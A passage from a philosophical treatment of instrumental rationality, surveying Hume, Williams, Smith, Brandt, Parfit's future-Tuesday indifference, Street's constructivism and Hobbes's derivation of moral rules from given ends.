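Hume also applies the argument to moral rules. Morality influences what people do and reason alone does not, so moral distinctions do not come from reason alone. He compares the murder of a parent to a sapling that outgrows and kills the oak it came from. Hume claims that every relation reason can find in the murder is also present in the sapling's case, yet nobody blames the sapling. To the objection that a murderer has a will, he replies that the will only causes the act and does not alter the relations. This reply is inadequate, because a child who knows whom he is killing does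 seem to stand in a relation to his parent that no tree stands in. Hume's better argument is that knowing what virtue is differs from conforming one's will to it, so a philosopher who discovered eternal moral relations would still have to show that they move every rational mind. These arguments leave room for moral rules that serve passions people already have.

### The sceptical reading

"Humean" is now the standard label for instrumentalism, but Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, argues that Hume was not an instrumentalist. Instrumentalists accept only one form of practical reasoning, in which a person who has a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it is committed to wanting the means. Hume's arguments rule out even this form. He holds that all reasoning is either mathematical or empirical and that neither kind has practical conclusions, so reasoning about means cannot have them.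 He also holds that no passion can be contrary to reason, so lacking a desire to take the means cannot be contrary to reason either.

Millgram adapts Hume's example of desiring a fruit. A woman wants a persimmon and plans a trip to the corner market, then remembers that the market has none. Most people would lose the desire to go there. On Hume's account, as Millgram reads it, this is a lucky fact about how people are made, and she would be making no mistake if her desire persisted. The text supports this reading. Hume says that when a passion accompanies a false judgement, the judgement, not the passion, is properly called unreasonable, and that calling the action unreasonable is a "figurative and improper" way of speaking.

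Defenders of the traditional reading point out that Hume denies only that reason *alone* produces action, so he may have meant that means-end reasoning must start from a desire. Millgram replies that nearly all reasoning needs premises. If a desire were one of them, the rest of the process would still be reasoning, and Hume would have had no grounds for calling reason inert.

Jean Hampton reached a similar conclusion by asking what authority Hume could give to advice such as "if you want to catch the train, leave now". As Persu explains in *Instrumentelle Rationalität und Skeptizismus*, Hampton grants that Hume lets reason calculate which means will work, but she argues that he has no norm that condemns someone who does the calculation and ignores the result. Hume could call that person imprudent, but Hampton thinks this is a different charge, because some imprudent actions serve a short-term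 goal perfectly well and calling someone imprudent doesn't mean that she has made a mistake.

Korsgaard also reads Hume as a sceptic about practical reason. She describes a being who can work out the means to her ends but is not motivated by what she finds. Rage, depression or grief sometimes puts human beings in this position, stopping them from doing what they know to be necessary. If instrumental reason were only knowledge of causes, there would be nothing irrational about such people. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Korsgaard concludes that Hume's texts cannot supply a requirement to take the means to our ends, and that there would be no such requirement unless other principles directed us to certain ends.

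Kieran Setiya objects that these readers are too quick to conclude that what Hume denies to reason, he denies altogether. Hume also denied that reason determines us to infer effects from causes. He attributed these inferences to custom, but he didn't tell people to stop making them, and he praised the wise man for proportioning belief to evidence. Setiya suggests treating the passage from ends to means the same way. People can do it well or badly by the standards of virtue, even though it is not the work of reason in Hume's narrow sense. Hume's list of virtues includes prudence, frugality and industry. Persu finds this more convincing than Hampton's reading, and Schmidt likewise takes Hume to hold that a prudent action is in that respect virtuous.

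Setiya is right that Hume had standards for conduct, but they are not the instrumentalist's standards. Setiya himself calls the resulting position a radical anti-instrumentalism. On his reading, we cannot evaluate a practical inference without considering what it is about.

### The burning hotel

John Broome illustrates the difference with the case of a man who knows that his hotel is on fire and that he will escape only if he intends to go through the open window. The man intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the fire kills him.

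This man has no false beliefs, so Hume's two kinds of error do not apply to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Hume must either call the case impossible or deny that it involves any instrumental irrationality. The case seems possible, so on the sceptical reading Hume has to say that the man is not irrational. The means-end requirement gives the more natural verdict that he is irrational, because he intends to live but does not intend to go through the window.

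On Setiya's reading, Hume can at least call the singer imprudent. But suppose a different guest intends to burn the hotel down, knows that he must strike a match to do it, and sits singing with the matchbox in his lap. His attitudes clash in the same way as the first man's, so an instrumentalist will call him just as incoherent. If virtue sets the standard, however, his failure to act on his plan may not be a defect.

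Hume's account also finds error where there is no instrumental irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a driver who intends to go to Memphis, falsely believes that he must stay on 95N to get there, and intends to stay on it. Hume would find an error in the driver's belief. Yet the driver's attitudes fit together, and he may have had excellent evidence about the road. So a false belief is neither necessary nor sufficient for instrumental irrationality.

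This is awkward for anyone who wants Hume's support for the view that reason governs means but not ends. If reason is only the discovery of truth, it cannot require the singer to climb out of the window. If it also includes a norm of coherence, a critic can ask whether it includes norms about ends as well. The *Treatise* does not supply a good answer to that question, though an instrumentalist may have one.

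Hume recognized only mathematical and empirical reasoning, whereas someone who believed in practical reasoning would count it as a third kind. Millgram (1997), in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)*, traces Hume's confidence in this narrow view to his theory of how thoughts get their content. Hume took thoughts to be something like pictures, which are about whatever they resemble and ultimately derive from. But the same picture of a golden mountain might serve equally well in believing that there is one, imagining one or wanting one. Hume used vividness to tell beliefs from imaginings, and because vividness varies only in degree, the scale had no obvious place for desires. Millgram argues that some of Hume's later arguments about morality also depend on this theory of content, which philosophers no longer accept.

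Hubin (1999), who defends a Humean view himself, says in *What's Special About Humeanism* that Hume seems to have had nothing that could count as a theory of practical rationality. He calls the modern theories descendants of Hume's, and they need arguments of their own.

### Smith's argument about motivation

The best-known modern argument for the Humean theory of motivation starts from a difference between beliefs and desires that philosophers call "direction of fit". They often illustrate it with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list has butter on it and the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If he buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's record. A belief is like the record because it ought to fit the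 world, whereas a desire is like the shopping list because the world needs changing when the two don't match.

Michael Smith, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), and again in *The Moral Problem* (1994), used it to argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a motivating reason to do something has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to have a desire.

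So anyone with a motivating reason has a desire. A motivating reason is whatever explains an action from the agent's point of view, whether or not it is a good reason. Smith explains direction of fit by what happens to a belief or desire when a person sees that things are not as she believes or desires them to be. If she believes there is milk in the fridge but opens the door and finds none, the belief will tend to disappear. A desire that there be milk there will tend to persist and lead her to buy some.

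The singer on the windowsill is not a counterexample to this theory. He wants to live and has a belief about how to do it, yet he doesn't move, but the theory is only that he won't climb out without a desire. It also gives no grounds for criticising him, because it is about what produces action and not what anyone ought to do.

Thomas Nagel saw that a desire might be present in every action without doing much to explain it. *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), his book on prudence and concern for others, distinguishes desires that come over us, such as hunger, from desires we arrive at by deliberating, which Nagel calls motivated desires. When a hungry man finds nothing to eat at home and decides to go shopping, his hunger helps explain why he now wants to go. His motivated desire depends on another desire, but Nagel denied that all motivated desires do. Someone who realises that she will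 have a reason to speak Italian next year may come to want to learn it now. On Nagel's account, she wants to learn because she recognises that reason, and she needs no earlier desire about her future.

Smith's argument leaves this possibility open, because it concerns the state a motivated person is in, not how she got there. Sinhababu (2009) separates two claims that defenders of the Humean theory often make together. The first is that motivation requires a desire. The second, which he calls DODI ("desire out, desire in"), is that reasoning can produce a new desire only if it starts from an existing one. Without the second claim, he observes, reason seems to be the master of the passions. If Nagel is right about the Italian learner, the first claim is true and the second is false.

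To refute DODI, Nagel must show that recognising a future reason makes it *rational* to want to prepare for it, not just that beliefs can cause desires. Hume himself thought that a belief about pleasure or pain can act on the passions much as a present feeling does. A blow to the head might also cause a new desire, but that wouldn't be reasoning. The defender of DODI can reply that the Italian learner had a standing desire for her future to go well, which she never noticed because it was always there. But the defender may end up inventing such a desire whenever DODI would otherwise fail.

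Other critics attack Smith's third premise by suggesting that a single state might both fit the world and make the world fit it. A woman's conviction that her friend needs help, for instance, might both describe the friend's situation and move the woman to act. J. E. J. Altham called such states "besires". Millgram raises a similar possibility against Hume when he asks why a mental state can't be both "world-guided and action-guiding", as emotions seem to be. Fear of a dog, for example, seems both to register a danger and to make a person back away.

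Smith has two replies. If a besire had only one content, such as that the friend is well, it would have to both disappear and persist when the woman saw that the friend was ill. If it instead has two contents, representing the friend's need and aiming at helping her, the two parts can separate. A depressed woman may still believe that her friend needs help but no longer want to provide it, which suggests that there were two states all along.

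John McDowell would reject that description. In his view, a virtuous person's perception of what matters in a situation can't be divided into neutral information and an added desire. He would say that the depressed woman no longer sees her friend's need as she used to, even if she would describe it in the same words. Smith's example shows that some belief survives when the motivation goes, but not that she still believes everything she did before. But McDowell's position would be stronger if he could identify the change in her understanding by something other than her failure to help.

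### Williams on internal reasons

Smith's argument concerns what moves people, whereas Bernard Williams asked what it takes for someone to *have* a reason, whether or not she acts on it. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if she could come to be motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from motivations she already has. Those motivations include loyalties, projects and habits of evaluation as well as desires in the ordinary sense. Williams called such reasons "internal". An "external" reason would hold for a person whatever her motivations were, and he doubted that there are any.

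Williams denies that every present desire gives a reason to act on it. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. According to Williams, he has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. The false belief would explain why he drank it, but sound deliberation would correct the belief. A person can also have a reason without knowing it. If there is gin in the next room, this man has a reason to go there.

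According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who intends to drink the petrol may be perfectly coherent, though on an objective desire-based theory she has no reason to drink it. The singer on the windowsill, by contrast, has an excellent reason to climb out, since he wants to live, but he is incoherent.

Williams also allows deliberation to be more than a search for means. A person can work out how to combine several projects, decide what would be an entertaining evening, or vividly imagine what an action would be like and find that she no longer wants to do it. Deliberation can therefore give her new ends and take away old ones, but it has to start from motivations she already has.

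Williams argues that reasons depend on motivation because people sometimes act for the reasons they have, so a reason must be able to explain an action. His example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story whose family is proud of its military tradition and insists that he join the army. Owen hates everything about military life. If he has no motivation that joining would serve, the tradition alone can't explain his joining. It could explain it if he came to believe that the tradition gave him a reason, but Williams asks what he would then believe, and how he could reach that belief by reasoning and not merely by conversion.

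The obvious objection is that people can lack desires they ought to have. Dorsey (2008), in *Hume's Internalism Reconsidered*, describes the intuition that someone who could save millions from devastating poverty by making a tiny sacrifice has a reason to do it. This seems true even if he doesn't care about the poor and no amount of deliberation would make him care. His indifference seems to be part of what is wrong with him. An ordinary callous person is enough to raise the objection, though Derek Parfit and Sharon Street have debated stranger preferences.

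In a later essay, Williams imagined a man who mistreats his wife and, when told that he has a reason to be nicer to her, replies that he doesn't care. Williams was willing to call this man selfish, brutal and much else. He denied only that the man must have a reason to change, and asked what saying he had one would add to these criticisms. His opponents can answer that it adds the most important one, that the wife's suffering counts against what her husband does whether or not he could come to see that it does. Williams is right that pointing this out may not move the husband, but a claim about what counts against his conduct can be true without persuading him.

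Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, makes a different reply. She accepts that reasons must be able to motivate a rational person but denies that this limits what they can be. If some principle of reason required everyone to respect other people, then sound deliberation would include that principle, and a husband who remained unmoved would not be fully rational. So the fact that a principle fails to move some people does not show that it is not a principle of reason. A Humean has to argue separately that reason contains no principles of this kind, and a Kantian has to produce one.

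### How the two theories come apart

Suppose Petra sees her neighbour fall on the ice and break his ankle. She doesn't care about him, and helping him would serve nothing else she wants. If the Humean theory of motivation is true, she won't help unless she acquires a desire that moves her to. It doesn't follow that she has no reason to help. A value-based theorist can accept everything Smith says about motivation and still hold that the neighbour's broken ankle gives Petra a reason to help, which she is ignoring.

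The converse inference also fails. Suppose that besires exist, and that Petra's conviction that she has a duty to help him moves her to cross the street without any separate desire. The Humean theory of motivation is then false. But a Humean about reasons could still maintain that she had no reason to cross, because crossing served nothing she wanted and sound deliberation from her existing motivations would not have led her to cross.

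Smith accepts the Humean theory of motivation but not the Humean theory of reasons. In *The Moral Problem* he argues that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, and he expects fully rational people to converge in their desires. Millgram nevertheless cites Smith's 1987 paper as an example of instrumentalism about practical reasoning, which shows how easy it is to confuse the two theories.

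Getting from one theory to the other takes extra premises:

1. A person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could motivate her to do it.
2. Motivation always needs a desire.
3. Deliberation can produce a new desire only from desires the person already has.

Together these premises imply that Petra has a reason to help only if something she already desires could lead her to it. Williams argued for the first premise and Smith for the second. The third is DODI, which Nagel and Korsgaard reject. The question about ends depends mostly on this third premise. If reasoning can produce a desire without drawing on a prior one, Petra might reason her way to a new concern for her neighbour, even if the Humean theory of motivation is true.

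By itself, then, the Humean theory of motivation implies that an end can't move someone who doesn't want it, but it allows that reason could make her want it. If DODI is added, reasoning can still revise a person's ends in the light of her other ends, but it can't produce her first ends. Nick Bostrom argues that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be, and he says that this thesis does not need the Humean theory of motivation.

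The Humean theory of reasons has more direct consequences. If it is true, an end gives Petra no reason unless something in her motivations supports it, however admirable the end is. Moral rules likewise give reasons only to people whose motivations they serve. But the theory does not specify what those motivations are. If no one could be an agent without some particular desire, a Humean could agree that every agent has the reasons that come with it.

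## How far reasoning can criticise or change final ends

Even if reasoning cannot give a person her first final ends, it may still change the ones she has. Philosophers have described several ways this happens. In each, the result depends on the ends she starts with, so two people with different starting ends might both reason faultlessly and still finish with different ends.

### Ends that rest on false beliefs

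Suppose Lena owns a small painting that she believes to be by Vermeer. She wants it to survive for its own sake and has left instructions for its care after her death. Then a laboratory finds a pigment in it that nobody made before 1900, and Lena stops caring what happens to it.

Preserving the painting was one of Lena's final ends until she learned from the laboratory that Vermeer hadn't painted it. The finding removed that end only because she cared about the painting as Vermeer's work. A friend who wanted it preserved because of the way the light falls on the table could accept the finding and still want it preserved. The only rule that applies to both of them is that they should believe what the evidence supports, and that rule doesn't determine whether they should want the painting preserved.

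This kind of correction therefore works only on ends that depend on a false belief, and the madman's wish for a nuclear war may not depend on one.

### Making a vague end specific

Many ends are too vague to act on. Someone who wants an interesting career can't look for the means to it until she has decided what would count as one. David Wiggins, drawing on Aristotle, argued that much practical deliberation consists in working this out. Aurel Kolnai, according to Sylvan in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, held the stronger view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends, and that working out which means will be effective is theoretical reasoning.

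Sylvan borrows an example from Henry Richardson. A diner wants something light and vegetarian, sees that the only such dish on the menu is a salad, thinks it would be very nice, and decides to have it. She has reasoned from a general intention to a specific one, but she wants to eat the salad for its own sake, not as a means to eating something light and vegetarian.

Philosophers disagree about whether to call this means-end reasoning. Schmidtz (2008) does so in *Choosing Ends*. For someone who wants aerobic exercise, he calls a two-mile run a "constitutive" end, because the run is the exercise rather than something that leads to it. Sylvan thinks this uses the word "means" too broadly and hides a real difference. On either view, the diner began by wanting something light and vegetarian, and a hungry meat-eater would have chosen something else from the same menu.

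When several specifications are possible, a person needs some way to choose among them. Schmidtz suggests that someone who wants exercise might ask whether running or an exercise bike is easier on his knees, which takes less time, and whether the bike will disturb the neighbours. If these questions don't settle the matter, he should just pick one and start. Richardson, in *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, proposes the more general standard of choosing the specification that best fits all of one's other ends. He thinks people can revise even their ultimate ends this way.

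This could greatly change what someone wants. A young lawyer who wants "success" may picture a partnership in a large firm. When she tries to say what success would be, she may find that the only version compatible with her love of her children and her hatred of travel is a small practice near home, and twenty years later she may not want the partnership.

But fit is a relation among ends that a person already has. Suppose that Ada and Bruno, the two councillors with an empty plot, both want to improve the town. Ada loves plants and quiet, so for her the garden is the best way to make that aim specific. Bruno reveres the town's war dead, so for him the monument is the best way, and neither has reasoned badly. Fit also doesn't settle which end one person should keep when two of her ends clash, because she can restore the fit by giving up either one. To choose between them, she has to care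 more about one already or rely on a view about which is more worth keeping, and that view would be a substantive value.

### Choosing an end in order to have one

Specification starts from an end that already has some content. Schmidtz wants to explain how a person could rationally acquire a final end that was not already there in outline. He imagines Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but wants to settle on a career. She decides to become a surgeon, and in time she pursues surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier end, settling on a career, "maieutic", from the Greek for midwifery. A maieutic end is one that a person achieves by coming to have other ends.

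Schmidtz argues that a person's reasons for choosing an end can differ from her reasons for pursuing it. He is answering the natural objection that if Kate chose surgery in order to settle on a career, surgery is only a means for her. He uses himself as an example. He may have cultivated a love of writing partly to help him get a job at a research university, but it is hardly plausible that he must therefore stop wanting to write when he retires.

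A second Kate became a surgeon for the prestige. If she stops caring about prestige, she loses her reason to be a surgeon. The first Kate no longer has the goal of settling on a career, but only because she has achieved it, and she has as much reason to operate as before. She can still value having a career without pursuing one. Schmidtz compares this to owning a car, which is always valuable to its owner but which the owner pursues only if the parking brake fails on a hill.

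This answers the objection well and shows that a person can have instrumental reasons to acquire a final end, just as Amelia had instrumental reasons to give one up. It gives much less guidance about which end to acquire, since law or carpentry would also have given Kate a career. Schmidtz narrows the options by pointing to ends that people find themselves with, such as staying alive and being good at what they do. These ends count against careers that would probably kill her or for which she has no talent, but they leave many others.

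A critic might add that a reason to *have* an end is different from a reason that favours the thing itself. If a millionaire offered to pay Kate to develop a sincere passion for bottle tops, she would have a reason to develop it, but bottle tops would be no more worth collecting than before. A value-based theorist will say that maieutic ends supply only the first kind of reason. An instrumentalist can accept this, since he doesn't believe there are reasons of the second kind for final ends. Schmidtz himself presents his model as an extension of means-end reasoning that adds no new norms to it.

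Schmidtz also argues that such reasoning need not leave any end without a justification. The chain runs as follows:

1. Kate performs operations as a means to her final end of being a surgeon.
2. Choosing that end was a means to settling on a career.
3. Settling on a career was a way of finding something to live for.
4. Having something to live for strengthens her will to survive, and so helps her to survive.
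5. Surviving is a means to being a surgeon.

The last step leads back to the first. Survival began as an instinct, but Kate now has a reason for it. Schmidtz compares such starting points to launching pads, which are meant to be left behind. He holds that once every link has a justification, the chain as a whole needs no further justification.

However, a much less attractive life can have the same structure. Suppose Viktor devotes himself to ruining a rival family. This gives him something to live for, which strengthens his will to survive, and he has to survive to continue ruining them. If the circle justifies Kate's ends, it justifies Viktor's too. Schmidtz could accept this, since he aims only to show that a final end *can* be rationally chosen. He also grants that the argument doesn't work for a person with no desire to live, unless some other desire, perhaps for happiness or to avoid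 boredom, takes its place. The argument therefore needs an initial desire, even if the person may later leave that desire behind.

### Brandt's test

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires that people already have, however they acquired them. He asked which desires would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, and makes no mistakes of logic. A desire that would disappear under this treatment is irrational. In a passage that Adrian Piper quotes in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Brandt says that a rational desire "can confront, or will even be produced by, awareness of the truth".

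Suppose Tom grew up in poverty and is now rich, but still hates to spend anything and wants a growing bank balance for its own sake. Unlike Lena, he has no false belief to correct, since he knows exactly how much money he has. But he may never have thought about it clearly while deciding whether to buy something. Under Brandt's treatment, he would dwell on the size of his fortune, how little of it he could ever use, and how his fear of spending began. Brandt would count the craving as irrational if it then faded and as rational for Tom if it persisted, whatever his friends might think of it.

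Brandt wanted the test to rely on facts and logic alone, with no judgements about which desires are good. The result therefore depends on Tom's psychology. His brother might go on hoarding after the same childhood and the same treatment, and the desire that failed the test in Tom's case would then pass it in his brother's.

It is also unclear why surviving vivid exposure to the facts should count in a desire's favour, as Brandt held. A man who vividly pictured his companions' digestion might lose all desire to have dinner with them, but nobody would conclude that it had been irrational to enjoy their company. Because these facts did change what the man wanted, Brandt could dismiss them as irrelevant only by judging which changes in desire are improvements, and he was trying to do without such judgements.

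Fehige uses vividness differently, to say what a person's ends are. Roughly, something is dear to her if she would be pleased when she fully represented it to herself. A plumber thinking only about a dripping tap still cares about his children, because the thought of them being happy would please him if he had it. Fehige sees that the formula goes wrong for someone on a drug that makes her enthusiastic about everything. He thinks theorists can rule out such cases one by one and adjust the details to suit the role of desire in their account of rationality. That is reasonable for a definition, but the account of rationality then guides the adjustments and needs its own defence.

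Brandt argued for a moral code by asking what society benevolent people with rational desires would choose. Piper objects that these restrictions decide the outcome in advance. Without the restriction to benevolent people, almost any desire can pass the test, depending on who has it. Rawls's imaginary man who wants only to count blades of grass would pass if he still wanted to count them after considering all the facts.

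### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit thought that some ends are irrational even in a person who is consistent and knows all the facts. His best-known example, from *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984), is a man who cares about the quality of his future experiences in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on future Tuesdays. He would therefore choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a mildly painful one next Wednesday. He has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays. He knows that the pain will feel just as bad then as on any other day, and when Tuesday arrives he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

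Parfit objects that the man draws an arbitrary line. When asked why he prefers the agony, the man can say only that it will happen on a Tuesday, which seems to be no reason.

The man's preferences can be consistent on Monday, but they conflict with the ones he has on Tuesday. If the mild pain has a value of −1 and the agony a value of −100, then on Monday he counts the Wednesday operation as −1 and the Tuesday operation as 0. If he treats every gamble accordingly, he satisfies all four axioms. Suppose he is booked in for the mild operation on Wednesday, and the hospital charges a dollar to change an appointment. On Monday he pays a dollar to move to the agonising operation on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he is horrified and pays another dollar to move back. He now has his original appointment and two dollars less, much like Herb with his shares. If he foresees this on Monday he can keep his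 money, but his earlier and later preferences will still conflict.

He could end the conflict either by starting to care on Monday about Tuesday's pain or by not caring about the pain when Tuesday comes. Either change would make his attitudes consistent over time, so inconsistency can't be what is wrong with his indifference to agony.

Parfit's complaint about arbitrariness is closer to one of the rules Broome considered, which requires people to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in any way that could justify a preference. If the day of the week is never such a difference, agony on Tuesday should count as much as agony on Wednesday. This is very plausible, but a man who didn't care about agony on any day would also obey the rule. To show that he is making a mistake, Parfit needs the further claim that agony itself gives people a reason to avoid it.

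He makes that claim in *On What Matters* (2011). The philosopher T. R. Edward sets out the argument in three steps, where "subjectivism" is a version of the Humean theory of reasons on which only present desires count:

1. A person who does not care about his future agony has a reason to avoid it.
2. Subjectivism implies that he has no such reason.
3. So subjectivism is false.

Some people object that no actual person is like this. Parfit replies that many believers in Hell tried to stop sinning only when they fell ill and Hell seemed near. This is a good example of how little people can care about distant agony, though a subjectivist may suspect that those sinners cared all along and avoided thinking about it. In any case, an imaginary person is enough to test the theory. The argument depends on its first premise, which a subjectivist will reject.

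Julia Driver suggests that the claim that agony is bad looks arbitrary if nobody can explain why it is true. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, answers that we should expect the most fundamental truths to have no further explanation. For example, we may be unable to explain why no statement is both wholly true and wholly false, but this doesn't make us doubt it. He thinks that the claim that we have a reason to avoid agony may also be true without further explanation.

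The comparison answers the charge that the premise must be arbitrary because it has no explanation, but it doesn't show that the premise is true. The two cases also differ in an important way, because someone willing to accept any contradiction would find it hard to reason about anything, whereas Parfit's man can plan his week without difficulty.

Hume wrote that no quality in human nature "causes more fatal errors in our conduct" than our tendency to prefer what is near. Parfit concludes that Hume, despite his remark about preferring one's own lesser good, agreed with him that such preferences are contrary to reason and misstated his own view. The passage shows that Hume thought people could go badly wrong in what they prefer, but he could have meant that they were imprudent, which he considered a fault of character, not of reason.

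### Street's reply and a third kind of Tuesday

Sharon Street defends Parfit's man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She holds a form of constructivism on which a person's reasons depend on what follows from what she already values. As Walden describes the consequence, if a person's values don't support avoiding a pain, there is no ground for saying that she has a reason to avoid it. Street thinks the man seems irrational largely because Parfit describes him in so little detail, and that the impression weakens as we fill in his psychology.

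Richard Chappell describes the case of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). If the man minds the pain when Tuesday comes, his Monday plans harm his Tuesday self, who will try to undo them. It is almost as if a new person took over his body once a week. We may well object to what he does on Mondays, but perhaps for the same reason we object to hurting someone else.

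In Street's other version, a man called Indy is indifferent to Tuesday pain all week, including on Tuesdays, because each Tuesday his psychology changes and he becomes detached from whatever he feels, like a monk walking calmly over hot coals. Once we imagine this in detail, it is no longer obvious that Indy suffers on Tuesdays, so his choice of Tuesday for the operation looks sensible.

Chappell objects that Indy's indifference isn't really about Tuesdays. If his captors locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer what day it was. To test the original idea, we need someone whose experience of pain is the same every day and who discounts Tuesday's pain simply because it is Tuesday's. Chappell therefore offers a choice between two sessions on a machine that produces experiences:

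- intense suffering on Tuesday, with the person brainwashed into believing that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain
- moderate suffering on Wednesday.

If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable. Chappell concludes that genuine indifference to future Tuesdays seems as irrational as ever.

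This is a strong objection to the claim that a full description removes the appearance of irrationality. Street's description removed it by changing what the man would feel. She can still defend the man who chooses Tuesday, but only by saying directly that he has no reason to avoid an experience that will make him scream. She can't soften this by pointing out that he will want it to stop, because he will want that only while he is wrong about the date. If he learned the real date and kept his values, he would have to say that the agony didn't matter.

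Parfit's side should also concede that Chappell's man does not contradict himself and chooses with full knowledge of the facts. Chappell acknowledges that his own verdict on the case is intuitive. The intuition is some evidence for Parfit's premise that agony gives everyone a reason to avoid it, and many people will find it more convincing than any theory that conflicts with it. But it is evidence for a substantive value, and it does not provide an argument from anything the man accepts.

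### The coherent Caligula

Parfit's man harms only himself, but Allan Gibbard imagines an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, who aims at the suffering of others and makes no mistakes in pursuing it.

Such a person could satisfy the axioms, as we would expect from the relabelling argument. If he ranks all gambles in the opposite order to a benevolent woman, he is exactly as consistent as she is.

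Caligula's cruelty might survive Brandt's test too. Vividly imagining a victim's pain would put many people off cruelty, but it could be what Caligula enjoys most. Some people who find this horrifying will feel that there must be a contradiction in him somewhere. There may well be one in most cruel people, because they also want affection, admiration or to think well of themselves, and their cruelty gets in the way. Gibbard's Caligula has no such wants, so our experience of ordinary tyrants is a poor guide to whether he is coherent.

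Street's theory implies that Caligula has reason to torture people. Angra Mainyu, commenting on exapologist's blog post *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013), reports that Street softens this implication by separating moral reasons from a person's reasons overall. Caligula's conduct could then be extremely immoral even though he has most reason to continue. This resembles what Williams said about the man who mistreats his wife. Angra Mainyu adds that it seems plausible that Caligula would not be a good man whatever anyone's attitudes were, so Street may have to allow that moral truths, unlike reasons, don't depend on what people value. That position is possible, but it would mean that a person could know an act was wrong and have no reason to avoid it.

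Parfit avoids this result, but not with the argument about future agony alone. An egoist could agree that his own agony gives him a reason to avoid it and deny that a stranger's agony gives him any reason. To criticise Caligula, Parfit has to add that other people's suffering gives reasons to everyone, including those who enjoy it. He writes that he doesn't see how torturing people for fun could fail to be wrong. Nearly everyone will agree, and Street can too if she separates morality from reasons. Parfit and Street disagree about whether the wrongness of torture gives Caligula a reason to stop. On either view, his victims have excellent reasons to stop him, whether or not his reasoning is flawed.

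## How Hobbes and Gauthier reason from given ends to moral rules

Caligula's victims could try to restrain him without changing what he wants. If he needs their taxes, or they could kill him in his sleep, they can offer him terms that he has reason to accept even though he still enjoys their suffering. Hobbesian contractarians defend moral rules in the same way, by arguing that each person would get more of what she wants if everyone accepted limits on how they pursue their ends. Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version of this argument in *Leviathan* (1651, available online in modern spelling from Renascence Editions). David Gauthier gave the best-known recent version in *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

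### Hobbes on desire and the good

Hobbes thought that desires were motions in the body towards the things that cause them, and that aversions were motions away from their causes. In chapter 6 of *Leviathan*, he writes that a man calls good whatever he desires and evil whatever he hates. These words are relative to the person using them, "there being nothing simply and absolutely so", and nobody can find a common rule of good and evil in the nature of the objects. People who want a common rule have to get it from a sovereign, or from an arbitrator they agree to obey.

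Hobbes's point about how people use the word "good" doesn't by itself show that their ends can't be mistaken, since a man might call whatever he wants good and still be wrong about what is worth wanting. Hobbes's more important claim is that no fact beyond a man's desires makes something worth wanting. He supports this claim mainly with his picture of human beings as bodies in motion, which a believer in objective value will reject or call incomplete.

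Hobbes still gives reason a large role in deliberation. On his account, a person deliberates when she is alternately drawn to an action and repelled by it as she thinks of its consequences, and her will is the last appetite or aversion before she acts or holds back. The person who can foresee the most consequences deliberates best. Thinking of tomorrow's headache might put someone off a third glass of wine, but only because she already dislikes headaches.

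In chapter 11 Hobbes also denies that there is one highest goal for reason to discover. He rejects the "utmost aim" and "greatest good" of the old moral philosophers, and says happiness in this life consists in continually moving from one desired object to the next. He thinks everyone has a restless desire for power, but he treats this largely as a desire for means, since people can't be sure of keeping what they have without acquiring more.

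Hobbes thought that human psychology set some limits on what people could want. He could not conceive that anyone would take pleasure in other people's great harms without some further end, so he would have doubted that Gibbard's Caligula could exist. But he didn't argue that such a person would be reasoning badly.

### From equality and fear to peace

If reason supplies no ends, an argument for moral rules has to start from ends that people already have. Hobbes's argument runs roughly as follows:

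1. People fear death, want the things that a comfortable life requires, and hope to get them by working.
2. They are roughly equal in power, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with the help of allies.
3. They quarrel over things they can't all have, out of distrust, and over their reputations.
4. Where nobody is strong enough to keep them all in check, each person's safest course is to overpower others before they overpower him.
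5. Everyone therefore lives in a state of war, in which nobody can count on a normal lifespan or on keeping what he produces.
6. So each person has reason to seek peace when there is hope of getting it.
7. Peace requires people to give up the liberty to do whatever they like to one another, on condition that others do the same, and to keep their agreements.

Hobbes considers people to be at war as long as each knows that the others are ready to fight, even if they aren't constantly fighting. He compares war to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two.

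The last two steps contain what Hobbes calls the first three laws of nature: to seek peace, to lay down one's right to all things if others will, and to perform one's covenants. He adds others, including laws requiring gratitude, pardon for those who repent, and fair arbitration, and so derives a good deal of ordinary morality from fear and the wish for a comfortable life. For people too busy to follow the reasoning, he sums up these laws in the rule that we should not do to others what we would not want them to do to us.

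At the end of chapter 15, Hobbes says that people improperly call these rules laws. A law in the strict sense is the word of someone with a right to command. If we set aside God's commands, the rules are only "conclusions or theorems" about what helps people to preserve and defend themselves. A man should always want them to take effect, but he need not act on them where nobody else does, since he would only make himself "a prey to others".

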